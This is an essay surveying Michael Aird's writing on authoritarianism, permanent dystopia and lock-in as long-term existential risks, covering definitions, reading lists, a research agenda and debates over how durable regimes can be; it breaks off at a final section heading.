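# Michael Aird on authoritarianism, dystopia and lock-in as long-term risks

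## How a surviving civilisation can count as an existential catastrophe

Michael Aird, a researcher, wrote a series of posts in 2020 and 2021 about futures in which humanity survives but stays permanently stuck under a terrible political or moral order. Most of them appeared on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. According to Rethink Priorities' *Senior Research Manager Michael Aird on Hear This Idea*, his background is in political and cognitive psychology and in teaching. He did strategy research for Convergence Analysis in 2020 and worked at Rethink Priorities in 2021. Longview Philanthropy's staff page *Michael Aird* now lists him as AI Program Director, leading its AI grantmaking.

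The posts start from longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. Much of its appeal comes from scale. If humanity could last for billions of years, then nearly everything that could go well or badly still lies ahead, and an event that closes off most of that future does far more harm than the deaths it causes at the time. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord calls such an event an existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, meaning all the futures that remain open to it. Extinction is the obvious case, but Ord adds two in which people survive. One is an unrecoverable collapse, in which civilisation falls and never comes back. The other is an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives, perhaps with its cities and technology intact, but is stuck in a form that has little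 or no value. Ord treats all of these as kinds of lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes extremely hard to reverse (in value lock-in, a set of values becomes fixed).

Ord then sorts dystopias by how many of the people living under them want them. The EA Forum's wiki entry *Dystopia* gives an example of each kind. An undesired dystopia, which nobody wants, can persist if people cannot coordinate to end it. The writer Scott Alexander imagines a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Every citizen hates the system but obeys, because the others will kill anyone who stops. An enforced dystopia, which some people want and impose on the rest, is the kind in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and North Korea is arguably an example on the scale of one country. For a desired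 dystopia, which most of its members favour, the entry borrows a scenario from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which people hand over more and more of life to digital copies of minds or to AI agents that turn out to have no conscious experience. The society remains rich and clever, but it contains nobody whose welfare matters.

Most of Aird's political writing concerns the enforced kind. Authoritarianism, the broad term and the one he came to prefer, is rule without real political competition or accountability. Totalitarianism is an extreme form of it that seeks control over nearly every part of life. Stable (or "robust") totalitarianism is able to last indefinitely, and it is most worrying if it is also global, since no rival state would remain outside it. Democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions, often by elected leaders, would come much earlier in the chain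 of causes leading to a catastrophe. It might be a risk factor, something that makes existential catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. A security factor makes existential catastrophe less likely.

### How much must go, and how fast

In April 2020 Aird tried to make this vocabulary clearer in *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for Convergence Analysis, mostly by distinguishing terms that people conflate. He says at the outset that the post summarises and analyses existing ideas more than it proposes new ones.

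An existential risk is the chance that an existential catastrophe happens, not the catastrophe itself. Aird's example of confusing the two is a paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who give each pandemic arising from a certain kind of research a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Taken literally, this makes little sense, because any global pandemic already carries at least some small risk of extinction. Presumably they meant that one such pandemic in ten thousand would end in extinction. The distinction also applies to politics. A government that builds an enormous surveillance apparatus may raise existential risk a good deal, but the catastrophe happens only if the resulting order closes off humanity's better futures.

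People also say "existential" when they mean "extinction", and Aird recommends that they just say "extinction". If "existential catastrophe" meant only extinction, a permanent global tyranny would not count as one. Greaves (2023) makes the same point more formally in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, and finds that a definition in terms of the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life is too narrow. Among other cases, it misses an oppressive regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world and keeps most future people in very poor conditions.

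Ord's definition of existential catastrophe explicitly includes cases where very little of humanity's potential remains. Aird worried that readers would take "destruction" to mean total destruction, and proposed "the destruction of the vast majority of humanity's long-term potential" instead. One commenter replied that Ord's short definition was better without the four extra words. They are surely unnecessary for extinction, which leaves nothing behind, but they matter for dystopia. Almost any regime leaves something of value, if only some friendships and a remote chance of revolt, so a strict reader of "destruction" could conclude that no tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe. The exact threshold is still unclear, because Ord leaves it vague on purpose and Aird offers no number.

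Aird uses the term "non-existential trajectory changes" for persistent changes to the course of the future that destroy some of humanity's potential, but less than the vast majority of it. He adds that "non-existential" does not mean "not important".

The last part of the post deals with speed. Discussions of existential catastrophe tend to picture a sudden and visible event such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. Aird argues that the concept requires neither suddenness nor visibility. Ord dates a climate catastrophe to the point of no return, even if the worst effects come long afterwards. Ord also allows that merely freezing the current state of civilisation could qualify, if humanity's potential greatly exceeds it, and compares this to parents who choose not to educate their child: there is no immediate suffering, yet the damage may already be done. A world could settle for ever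 on a single fundamentalist religion, or never come to recognise some serious injustice, and its inhabitants would see nothing amiss. (One proposed guard against this is a "long reflection", a period in which a secure humanity works out what is worth doing before it takes irreversible steps.)

Greaves raises a difficulty that Aird's post does not address. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the value of the future, then someone speaking shortly after a totalitarian takeover cannot know whether one has occurred, because the regime may still fall. The alternative is to define the catastrophe by the loss of expected value. A takeover would then count if it sharply lowered the value one could reasonably expect of the future, even if the regime later collapsed. Greaves suggests, without claiming that the argument is conclusive, that lost "potential", properly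 understood, also means lost expected value.

### A quiet tyranny on the diagrams

Aird returned to the subject in July 2020 with *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, which he wrote in his personal time and again described as primarily a summary of existing ideas. It contains three Venn diagrams with example scenarios in their regions. The sizes of the regions do not indicate likelihood.

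The diagrams are easiest to understand through an example in which a single government gains control of the whole world over a few decades, using emergency laws, captured courts and rigged elections. Hardly anyone dies and the economy keeps growing. By the end, no opposition could ever remove the government, and life under it holds little of value.

A future in which humanity survives but loses its potential is an existential catastrophe. Aird puts such futures under "failed continuation" in his first diagram.

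It is less clear whether a transition to totalitarian rule would also be a global catastrophe. Aird uses the loose definition that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković gave in 2008: serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. By their examples, an event with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage falls short, one with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of losses qualifies, and the range in between is vague. A takeover with little bloodshed and no economic slump would not qualify by these examples, so Aird allows that some transitions to totalitarian rule would be existential catastrophes without being global ones. One could object that billions of people living in fear looks like serious damage to human well-being, whatever the death toll, and that only the numerical examples exclude the case. Aird also notes that some other definitions of "global catastrophe" would include every existential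 catastrophe. Still, the classification matters in practice, because anyone who screens for disasters by death toll would miss such a takeover.

The third diagram adds suffering catastrophes. Aird had not seen the term before and formed it by analogy, to name what happens when a "suffering risk" comes true. He started from Daniel's 2017 definition, which requires suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth so far. He suggests that a stable global totalitarian regime could meet this definition by keeping many billions of people in slavery-like conditions, generation after generation. So a bloodless takeover might still lead to a suffering catastrophe, though a mild and stifling regime would probably not amount to one. In 2022 Aird added a newer definition from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on these risks. It requires the suffering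 to be significant relative to expected future suffering, and was partly meant to exclude a galaxy-wide utopia with occasional headaches. A tyranny confined to one planet may also be less likely to meet the newer definition, if one expects a great deal of suffering elsewhere.

Aird says in the post that all of these verdicts depend on a moral theory. On classical utilitarianism, a world in which everyone for ever lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries might count as a dystopia, because far more happiness was attainable. On a sufficiently suffering-focused view, almost anything short of the near-complete eradication of suffering might be an existential catastrophe, while Bostrom's society without consciousness might not be one at all. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness. Someone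 who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering could regard this as humanity's potential fulfilled, and would then call it a suffering catastrophe but not an existential one.

Whether the quiet tyranny counts as a catastrophe depends just as much on what one values, once we stop assuming that life under it holds little of value. Suppose its subjects are well fed and content. Someone who thinks self-government matters in itself will call the outcome a catastrophe straight away, while someone who counts only felt welfare has to ask how happy people are and how much happier they could have become under a political order that could change.

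### Replacing the words, or widening the aim

Both words in "existential catastrophe" can mislead, because nothing need cease to exist in a dystopia and people living in a desired dystopia need not notice a catastrophe. Venn diagrams show which labels can apply together, but not how much worse one outcome is than another. The boundaries are also vague, since it is unclear how large a "vast majority" must be, or how slim the chance of escape must be before a state is "unrecoverable". A more radical approach would drop the categories and assess any event, large or small, only by how much expected value it removes from the long-term future.

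Greaves has some sympathy with the complaint about "existential", but concludes only that a different word would be better. The concept would still need a definition. That seems right, and the radical approach has its own problems. It requires a theory of value just as much as the diagrams do, as well as probabilities that nobody has for the long-term effects of coups and elections. Its advantage is that it discourages people from treating everything below the threshold as negligible.

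*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, develops that last point at length in an argument against Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In its main counterexample, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons, and the chance that they cause extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce that chance to zero, but it would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and fix in place a higher level of authoritarian control, making future civilisation 5% less valuable at all future times. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the world government despite this loss.

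The arithmetic points the other way. The paper splits the effect of an action into two parts:

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks a baseline in which one does nothing useful. Suppose K_b is 1 and, for simplicity, bioterrorism is the only existential risk. The first part, the gain from lower risk, is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = 0.01. The second part, the change in how good the surviving future is, is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. In total, the world government lowers the expected value of the future by 0.04.

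A defender of Maxipok can reply that such cases hardly ever arise, because likely futures are either close to worthless or close to some very high value, with little in between. The paper calls this claim Dichotomy and considers three arguments for it. The first is that any decent civilisation eventually converges on a near-best form. The second is that value has a ceiling that many different futures would approach. The third is that the best uses of resources are so much better than the rest that only near-perfect futures have much value. The paper finds all three inadequate, and repeatedly uses the example of a permanent dictator. Someone with unshakeable control of the world could want almost anything, from the best outcome to the worst, and might learn what is morally valuable and not care, or take steps never to learn it. Resources could also be divided among groups with very different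 values, so the future could have any fraction of its possible value.

If that is right, stable authoritarian rule comes in degrees, and many of them are not bad enough to count as existential catastrophes as Ord and Aird define them. The 5% loss in the example is what Aird calls a non-existential trajectory change. In *Crucial questions for longtermists*, a list of open questions he posted for Convergence Analysis in July 2020, he asked how valuable it would be to work on such changes. The Forethought paper goes further and argues that this work rivals reducing existential risk. But Aird's category is wider in one respect, because it includes shifting probability from especially awful existential catastrophes to somewhat less awful ones. The formula above in effect gives every existential catastrophe a value of zero, so it cannot count the benefit of making a permanent tyranny less cruel.

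Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, says longtermists have moved some way towards the broader view but is unsure how far to follow them. Extinction clearly lasts, whereas the effects of most attempts to shape the distant future fade within centuries if not years. William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes on longtermism, replied with rough estimates. He gave a less than 1% chance that an event by 2100 stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a more than 50% chance that one meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation, though he thought the figure for predictable effects somewhat lower. These are one person's guesses, and they do not answer the worry that effects fade. The same worry applies to the world-government example, because if the extra authoritarian control faded after two centuries,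 the loss would be tiny beside a 1% chance of losing everything.

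## The request for books on authoritarian regimes, and the earlier list of sources

Whether authoritarian control fades after two centuries or never does depends partly on how such regimes hold on to power. Aird began collecting other people's writing on this before he published either of his posts on definitions. On 30 March 2020 he posted *Collection of sources related to dystopias and "robust totalitarianism"* on the EA Forum, a list with hardly any commentary.

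The main part of the list covers writing relevant to the long-term future. It has ten entries, counting "various works of fiction" as one. They include Ord's *The Precipice*, three papers by Bostrom, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, and "The Totalitarian Threat", a 2008 book chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan. Aird's short notes indicate that most of these works contain little about lasting tyranny. *The Precipice* has one section on dystopias. Tom Sittler's essay on arguments about AI risk has a "brief but valuable" section. One of Bostrom's papers touches on lasting totalitarianism "very briefly", and another describes scenarios that might count as dystopias, depending on definitions.

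A separate section lists three works on dictatorship in general, "without a focus on long-term future consequences": Frank Dikötter's *How to Be a Dictator*, a paper by Betty Glad on narcissism and absolute power, and a biography of Mao by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday. Aird put an asterisk beside anything he had not read and warned that it might not belong on the list. Glad's paper and the Mao biography have asterisks, but nothing in the main part of the list does.

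The division makes sense, since a biography can explain how Mao stayed in power for 27 years without considering whether anyone could do so for a thousand. But the second group, which was shorter and which Aird had mostly not read, is more likely to contain evidence about how dictatorships survive and fall. He said he would add to the list over time, and he later added an essay by David Althaus and Tobias Baumann on malevolent leaders, published a month after the original post.

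### Books to read and books to skip

On 2 February 2021 Aird asked the Forum's readers for books on authoritarianism, particular regimes that are arguably authoritarian (especially those of China, Russia and North Korea), democratic backsliding, and the possibility of stable or global totalitarianism. He asked which to read, which to skip, and where to find good summaries and reviews. He later added online courses and lecture series to the request. He knew of no biographies of the relevant leaders and asked for those too.

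Aird deliberately kept the request broad. He asked people who were unsure whether a book was relevant to mention it anyway and say what it seemed relevant to. This is reasonable when one doesn't know which field has the answer, but it also invites many suggestions unrelated to permanence. The topics did not include AI, which Aird asked about separately in July 2021 in *Books and lecture series relevant to AI governance*. Two of the China-related books he had already discussed came up again there.

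Aird also answered his own request in comments about the relevant books he had read. He gave many of them a rough rank among 44 "EA-related" books.

| Book | Rank out of 44 | Aird's advice |
|---|---|---|
| *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) | 1 | Recommended in general; for this topic, the section in chapter 5 |
| *The Dead Hand* (Hoffman, 2009) | 20 | Recommended in general, but probably not for Soviet or Russian politics |
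| *Destined for War* (Allison, 2017) | 24 | Recommended in general, but probably not for China's political system |
| *The Dictator's Handbook* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2012) | 25 | Recommended in general and for this topic |
| *Age of Ambition* (Osnos, 2014) | 26 | Recommended in general and for learning about China |
| *How to Be a Dictator* (Dikötter, 2019) | 38 | Unsure |
| *Animal Farm* (Orwell, 1945) | 42 | For enjoyment only |
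| *Brave New World* (Huxley, 1932) | 43 | Probably not; dull at times |

The ranks reflect how useful each book seemed to Aird overall, not how much it taught him about authoritarian rule, so *The Dead Hand*, mainly a history of the Cold War and its nuclear and biological weapons, can outrank *The Dictator's Handbook*. In *A ranked list of all EA-relevant (audio)books I've read*, Aird cautions against taking the order too seriously, because he had read most of the books before he decided to rank them and could not really know which had led to good outcomes in his life. A good book also ranks lower if he had already read another on the same subject.

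Aird found Dikötter's case studies interesting and important, but he doubted that knowing them would help him make decisions, and he remembered very little analysis apart from a rushed passage at the end. He seems to have wanted general explanations that he could apply to future regimes.

He had read very little about individual countries. *Age of Ambition* was the only book he had read that focused on China, since *Destined for War* is about the chance of a war between China and the United States. He listed only *The Dead Hand* on Russia and the Soviet Union, and nothing on North Korea. His longer ranked list, which he was still updating in 2023, has no book on North Korea either, and nobody who replied to the request suggested one.

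### One chapter and one novel

Caplan's chapter, which asks what could make a totalitarian regime last and spread across the world, was the only chapter-length or paper-length treatment of stable or global totalitarianism that Aird knew of. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* was the most detailed account he had seen of how such a system could arise and sustain itself. Aird took this as a sign that the topic needed more actual research. A novel more than 70 years old, he wrote, "shouldn't be one of the best sources on an important topic". He didn't rank the novel because he had read it before he came across effective altruism in late 2018.

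One commenter defended Orwell's credibility by arguing that he had fought on the left in the Spanish Civil War and was writing against a side he had once fought for, whereas most dystopian writers warn against people they already opposed. This is a good reason to trust him on how such regimes treat their subjects, but a weaker reason to trust him on how long one could last, because the Soviet state was only about thirty years old when the novel appeared. The novel also depicts three superstates that fight one another without end, so it offers little help with the case that worries longtermists most, a regime with no rivals left.

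Aird based his judgement on what he had come across, and he had not been reading for long. He says he may never have read a non-fiction book before late 2018. In another comment on the Forum, he said his complaint assumed that political science and international relations contain a lot of fairly relevant work, but that this work does not deal with totalitarianism that is global and very long-lasting. He added that he had checked neither assumption.

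In *Some history topics it might be very valuable to investigate*, a July 2020 post that proposes ten research topics, Aird had made a more precise guess about the gap. He wrote the post quickly, about six months into his research career and with basically no background in academic history, and called it merely a starting point. Its ninth topic is counterfactual history, and it covers two questions: what might have made regimes such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union last a long time, and how long they would then have lasted. He suggested that historians had studied the first question but neglected the second, though he called this "purely a guess".

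The tenth topic, which follows Althaus and Baumann's essay, is leaders with unusually high levels of sadism, psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism. Aird wanted to know whether Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Genghis Khan really had such traits, and whether the traits came before power or developed with it. The order matters for prevention, because screening candidates for office might help if the traits come first, but only limits on power will help if power produces them. He also asked which institutions had contained such people.

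Aird also complains more generally in the post that people in effective altruism without a background in history had written brief analyses of many of these topics, and others had possibly made big decisions based on them, but nobody had followed up with deeper work. He says he appreciated many of the brief analyses, but he worried about how much might depend on them.

### What readers suggested

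The most detailed reply on China came from someone who lived there, spoke Mandarin and had read about 50 books on the country in ten years. This reader recommended general portraits of Chinese society and some books on particular parts of government, including Richard McGregor's *The Party* and Philip Pan's *Out of Mao's Shadow*, but did not know of many that focused on authoritarianism. The reader thought journal articles by political scientists were more likely to cover it. There was also a far larger literature from Hong Kong and Taiwan in Chinese, which Aird could not read.

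Aird mostly listened to books, so he narrowed the suggestions further by checking which existed as audiobooks. He expected to get to *The Party* within months, along with *Why Nations Fail* by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Neither book is on his ranked list.

Another reader pointed to a syllabus on authoritarian politics and picked out the most interesting parts. A 1999 paper by Barbara Geddes compares how long different kinds of authoritarian regime last. Sheri Berman's 1997 article on the Weimar Republic describes how the Nazi Party used civic associations to expand its power, which challenges the assumption that a lively civil society protects democracy. Juan Linz's long 1975 study discusses definitions of totalitarianism and criticisms of the concept. The reader also suggested an earlier book by Acemoglu and Robinson, *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*,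 which models how countries move into and out of authoritarian rule. Of all the suggestions, Geddes's paper is the most relevant to the question of permanence, though it was already more than twenty years old when the reader suggested it.

Someone else mentioned the historian Timothy Snyder, but hadn't read his books. Aird asked whether Snyder discussed stable or global authoritarianism in a level-headed way, because he suspected that some authors who seem to discuss it are only exaggerating. He then listened to *On Tyranny*, which takes under two hours, and watched Snyder's hour-long lecture "The Road to Unfreedom". Most of what he heard was familiar, seemed obvious, or left him sceptical. He thought *On Tyranny* might suit people who knew very little about Hitler or the Soviet Union, but he would probably advise better-informed readers against it. He hadn't read the full book of the same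 name as the lecture, and said it might be better.

### What political scientists have covered since

Four years later, in *14 Books on Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Haggard (2025) reviewed a selection of books published since 2020, including one of his own. He writes that the field has grown over twenty years after decades of little activity, partly because democratic decay is now happening closer to home.

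Anyone asking Aird's question about backsliding today would get a much better answer. Haggard's book with Robert Kaufman compares 16 cases and finds that polarisation is close to a necessary condition for backsliding. Leaders usually weaken the checks on their power in small steps, which disorients the opposition and lets people get used to each change. Erika Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Joe Wright trace much of the damage to parties that serve as a leader's personal instrument. Aleksandar Matovski argues that authoritarian rulers are so often popular because crises make people want a strong leader. Laura Gamboa contrasts Colombia, where the opposition worked through courts and the legislature and democracy survived, with Venezuela, where boycotts, strikes and a coup attempt only entrenched the government.

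None of the fourteen, as Haggard describes them, addresses whether an authoritarian order could become permanent, and none centres on China or North Korea. *Spin Dictators* perhaps comes closest. In it, Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman argue that modern autocrats rule by manipulating information and avoid extreme repression, which could be a durable way to govern. But Haggard wonders whether Guriev and Treisman would still say this about repression, given what has happened in Russia, and their book was only three years old. If a regime's methods can change that much in so short a time, forecasts over centuries look very unreliable. A contributor to another discussion on the Forum similarly found that research on backsliding seemed useful for judging whether a particular country was at risk, or for projecting a medium-term trend, but much less useful for long-run predictions about the whole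 world.

Haggard chose the books he found most interesting and was not searching for work on durability, though such work exists. In *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Levitsky and Way (2022) ask why regimes that came to power through a social revolution, such as the Soviet, Chinese, Vietnamese, Cuban and Iranian regimes, survive economic crises and mass discontent that would bring down others. They argue that radical change provokes a violent reaction, which at first threatens the new regime but eventually leaves it with a united elite and a strong state. Their opening chapter, *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, draws on a statistical analysis of all authoritarian regimes founded since 1900. Of the revolutionary ones, 71% lasted thirty years or more, compared with 19% of the rest.

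So Aird's guess was at least partly wrong if one extends it from historians to political scientists, who do study how long regimes last. But their evidence covers only decades. As a rough calculation, if 71% of revolutionary regimes survive thirty years and the risk of collapse stays constant, that risk is about 1.1% a year. The chance of lasting a century is then 0.71^(100/30), or about 32%, and the chance of lasting a thousand years is 0.71^(1000/30), or roughly 1 in 90,000. The true chance of lasting a thousand years would be higher if a few regimes are much sturdier than average, since those would be the ones left after the first century. Still, anyone who takes stable totalitarianism seriously has to explain why the risk of collapse would fall close to zero. Evidence from past regimes can't settle whether it would, because none of them ruled the whole world or had the technology that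 a future one might have.

Most work on this narrower question has come from the circles in which Aird was writing. In August 2022 Geoffrey Miller asked on the Forum, *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?* One commenter found it odd that so little thought had gone into an idea that people often raise when they introduce longtermism, and called for game theory on whether a ruling elite would have any rational interest in keeping such a state going for millennia. In October 2024 the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours published *Stable totalitarianism*, a long article on the subject. It credits a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman with the fullest discussion of how a ruler could use AI to entrench control. Caplan's chapter is therefore no longer the only long discussion of the subject, but 80,000 Hours knew of nobody whose work focused entirely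 on the problem.

These statements that little has been written are not fully independent of one another. The Forum's wiki entry, *Totalitarianism*, calls the literature on robust totalitarianism very small, but it cites Caplan's 2008 chapter for this and lists Aird's collection as further reading. A proper search of political science journals would be much better evidence of a gap than the impressions of a few people who read one another's work.

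Research on other institutions might also provide evidence about longer periods. In a reply to the history post, Jamie Harris of the Sentience Institute, which studies social movements, suggested asking why some churches, monarchies, armies, banks and corporations have lasted for centuries when others have not. He thought this was perhaps a lower priority than his other ideas, and guessed that social scientists would usually do such work better than historians. Comparing these institutions with regimes requires care, because an institution can keep its name for centuries while its beliefs and powers change almost completely. A totalitarian state that survived in that way might have stopped being totalitarian long before it fell.

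## The 2021 research agenda on authoritarianism and democracy

Aird's *Politics, Policy, and Security from a Broad Longtermist Perspective* is a preliminary research agenda for Rethink Priorities, about twenty pages long and last updated on 3 October 2021. It covers six topics: war and military technology; international relations and cooperation; better institutions and policies; protecting and spreading democracy; authoritarianism and dystopias; and the dangers and opportunities that China presents. Aird would probably have led the research, which was to start in 2022, after a project on nuclear risk. He calls the document an early draft and its questions illustrative. He had not yet spent much time defining them precisely or deciding which mattered most.

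The topics belong together mainly for practical reasons. Researching any of them requires much the same knowledge of history, political science and international relations, and an answer on one topic can change the advice on another. Aird notes that the more we should worry about stable, global authoritarianism, the less obvious it is that longtermists should support very intensive global cooperation, or want liberal democracies to be less able and willing to fight. Forethought's world-government example involves the same trade-off.

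The case for this research depends largely on how neglected the topic is. Aird was very uncertain whether extinction or other existential catastrophes were more likely, or easier to prevent, so he thought both deserved substantial attention. He thought people choosing a specialty should therefore mostly consider what others were neglecting and what they themselves were good at. He had the impression that there was much more rigorous work, both done and planned, on extinction than on other existential risks, and that the gap was perhaps widest for unrecoverable dystopia. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, since a topic can be neglected because nobody knows how to make progress on it.

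Aird includes this among six arguments against the agenda:

- Many of the questions may have little bearing on decisions that are key for the long-term future.
- Many may be too hard to answer, and the people best placed to act on the answers, such as the US government or elites in China, may be hard to influence.
- Other researchers may have studied the questions already, or may do so anyway.
- He and his colleagues may lack the right skills, credentials and connections.
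- The same staff time might do more good elsewhere.
- Some findings could be dangerous to publish.

He answers all six arguments together, writing briefly that Rethink Priorities should still give the agenda some staff time, partly because it could plan the research with these arguments in mind. That is a fair reply to the worries about dangerous findings and irrelevant questions, since researchers can keep such findings private and drop such questions. It is a weak reply to the worry about staff time, because even a well-planned project can be worth less than what the staff would otherwise do.

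Most of the planned work did not happen. When someone later asked how he had prioritised among the questions, Aird replied that he hadn't really developed the agenda further, or worked on its questions, since first writing and sharing it. Interns at Rethink Priorities produced some related pieces on democracy, global governance, institutional decision-making and futarchy, a proposal to use betting markets to help choose policies. But the one on democracy, Tom Barnes's framework for evaluating democracy-related interventions, is dated July 2021 on the EA Forum, before the October draft. Aird later co-led the organisation's team on AI governance. Rethink Priorities' page about him lists research on nuclear forecasting and AI governance, but nothing from this agenda. He gave no reason in his reply, but his move to AI governance suggests that he came to see AI as the better use of his time.

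### How a regime could damage the long-term future

Aird's first questions on authoritarianism are how longtermists should classify possible types of authoritarian system, which types deserve most attention, and through what pathways each could make the long-term future worse (or better). His examples of pathways are more frequent or more severe wars, a smaller chance of a successful long reflection, and a larger chance of an unrecoverable dystopia.

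He then asks for two separate estimates. One is the direct existential risk from global, stable authoritarianism, where the regime itself is the catastrophe because humanity never escapes it. The other is the size of authoritarianism as a risk factor, where the regime makes some other catastrophe more likely. A dictatorship that rules one large country for forty years and then collapses adds nothing to the first estimate, because it doesn't permanently close off anyone's future. But if it started a war that led to the release of a pathogen that killed everyone, it would count toward the second. Many ordinary dictatorships could be risk factors, since a regime doesn't have to be global or permanent to make another catastrophe more likely.

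The next questions concern causes. Aird asks how much each risk factor in Caplan's chapter raises the danger, how likely each is, and what else it would affect, because a factor that makes tyranny more likely, such as mass surveillance, may also make extinction less likely. He also asks whether changes in these factors could serve as a warning. If so, longtermists might leave the subject alone until the warning signs appeared, or prepare now so that they would have influence by then. The choice depends on how early the signs would appear, which nobody has estimated.

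Aird next considers the chances that an authoritarian regime emerges, spreads (above all to the whole world) and persists (above all indefinitely). It helps to consider these separately, because the chance of the full catastrophe is the product of all three, and a regime that emerges easily may be bad at spreading. Aird asks what military, economic and political advantages authoritarian states tend to have, and how these vary with the size of the state and the nature of its enemies. He also asks whether anyone in a position to build such a regime would want to.

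History could provide some evidence here, such as how much would have had to go differently for Nazi Germany to win the Second World War or for the Soviet Union to become the dominant world power, and how long their dominance might then have lasted. Aird had raised these questions in his list of history topics the year before, but their purpose is clearer in the agenda, where the answers would help estimate future risk. The risk looks considerable if Germany came close to controlling Eurasia and would have held it for centuries, but smaller, at least for regimes that depend on one man, if a German empire would probably have broken up in a struggle over who succeeded Hitler.

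The agenda also covers temporary dystopias. These aren't existential catastrophes, but Aird asks how much each kind would change the risk of later extinction, collapse or permanent dystopia. In his questions on China, he asks why some aspects of Chinese civilisation have lasted so long, and why Mohism, an ancient school of thought, almost died out when others survived. He suggests that comparing institutions or ideas that were alike in most respects but differed in how long they lasted would leave fewer possible explanations for the difference.

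### Authoritarianism or totalitarianism

Aird had the impression that longtermists often focused on totalitarianism, or used the word almost interchangeably with "authoritarianism", whereas political scientists usually distinguish the two. He chose "authoritarianism", the broader word, for the agenda because it wasn't obvious to him that totalitarianism was the bigger problem. He guessed that stable totalitarianism would have worse effects than other stable authoritarian regimes but was less likely to arise.

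Some invented numbers show how such a trade-off could come out. Suppose stable totalitarianism has a 0.5% chance of arising and would destroy 95% of the value of the future, while a milder stable authoritarianism has a 2% chance and would destroy 40%. The expected losses are:

Totalitarianism: 0.005 × 0.95 = 0.00475

Milder authoritarianism: 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008

The milder kind therefore reduces the future's expected value by about 0.8%, compared with about 0.5% for totalitarianism, and would deserve more attention. Small changes to the assumptions reverse this ranking. If the milder kind has only a 1% chance of occurring, its expected loss falls to 0.4%. If life under totalitarianism is so bad that the future is worse than no future at all, the loss from totalitarianism can exceed 100%, and a loss of 200% would raise its expected loss to 1%.

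With the original numbers, the milder regime would be a non-existential trajectory change, so someone who counted only existential catastrophes would ignore the larger expected loss.

The example also treats a regime's arising and lasting as one event, but Aird's guess is only about arising. A government that controls nearly every part of life may be harder to build but also harder to overthrow. The durable revolutionary regimes in Levitsky and Way's data include the Soviet and Chinese ones, which were totalitarian for part of their history. If total control makes a regime last longer, totalitarianism could be the more likely of the two to become permanent, even though it is rarer.

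Aird also proposed renaming the Forum's wiki entry on totalitarianism "Authoritarianism". He thought it very plausible that both kinds of regime would harm the long-term future in mostly the same ways, chiefly through premature or bad lock-in. The editor who had drafted the entry slightly preferred "totalitarianism" because the clearest totalitarian regimes look more like the scenarios that most worry longtermists. The editor also raised the possibility of separate articles, but Aird thought the two subjects overlapped too much and received too little attention for that. He suggested an article on authoritarianism that would mostly discuss totalitarianism but make clear that other types of authoritarianism might matter too.

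Aird acknowledged that he knew of no detailed argument for either position, so the wiki would have to take its own stance or repeat what he saw as the oversights of a tiny literature. He wondered whether publishing his agenda with a short explanatory post would give the entry a source. The entry is still called "Totalitarianism" and was last edited in June 2022.

The features listed in the EA Forum entry partly support Aird's preference. They include a radical official ideology, a single party, a centrally planned economy and widespread terror. A future regime could keep a market economy, use terror sparingly and have no ideology beyond staying in power, and still be impossible to remove. It would not be totalitarian by this list, so an estimate of the risk from totalitarianism would leave it out. The editor is probably right about which regimes people worry about, but those people may be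 picturing twentieth-century regimes.

### Is less democracy always worse?

In the agenda's section on democracy, Aird warned against assuming that democracy, or action to protect or spread it, is always or entirely good. Giving the public more influence may sometimes produce policies that are more short-sighted, ill-informed or incoherent. Countries that try to impose regime change on others, or merely seem likely to, could cause war or instability, and they give the threatened governments a reason to acquire weapons of mass destruction. He therefore thought it might be especially important to ask which popular ways of promoting democracy backfire.

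Aird treats democracy as several features that can vary separately. A country can have fair elections and weak courts, or the reverse, and he asks which of these differences matter for the long-term future. He also asks how the effects of a small shift towards democracy would differ between the United States, India and China.

Aird leaves open whether democratic backsliding has effects similar to those of authoritarianism, makes authoritarianism and dystopia meaningfully more likely, or is much less extreme and less relevant. A longtermist who accepts the last possibility could regret the decline of a democracy's courts and newspapers and still think it would have almost no effect on the long-term future.

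A Forum reader who listed political science studies on democratic backsliding said a common finding was that well-established democracies are resilient to coups, and perhaps to takeover by their own elected leaders. If so, backsliding in such a country need not end in dictatorship. But a general pattern is weaker evidence about the few countries that matter most. If a state with a real chance of dominating the world became a dictatorship, the recovery of a dozen smaller democracies would do little to make up for it. Backsliding could also matter without leading to dictatorship, if a weakened democracy makes one bad and irreversible decision.

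### Garfinkel's thousand-year forecast

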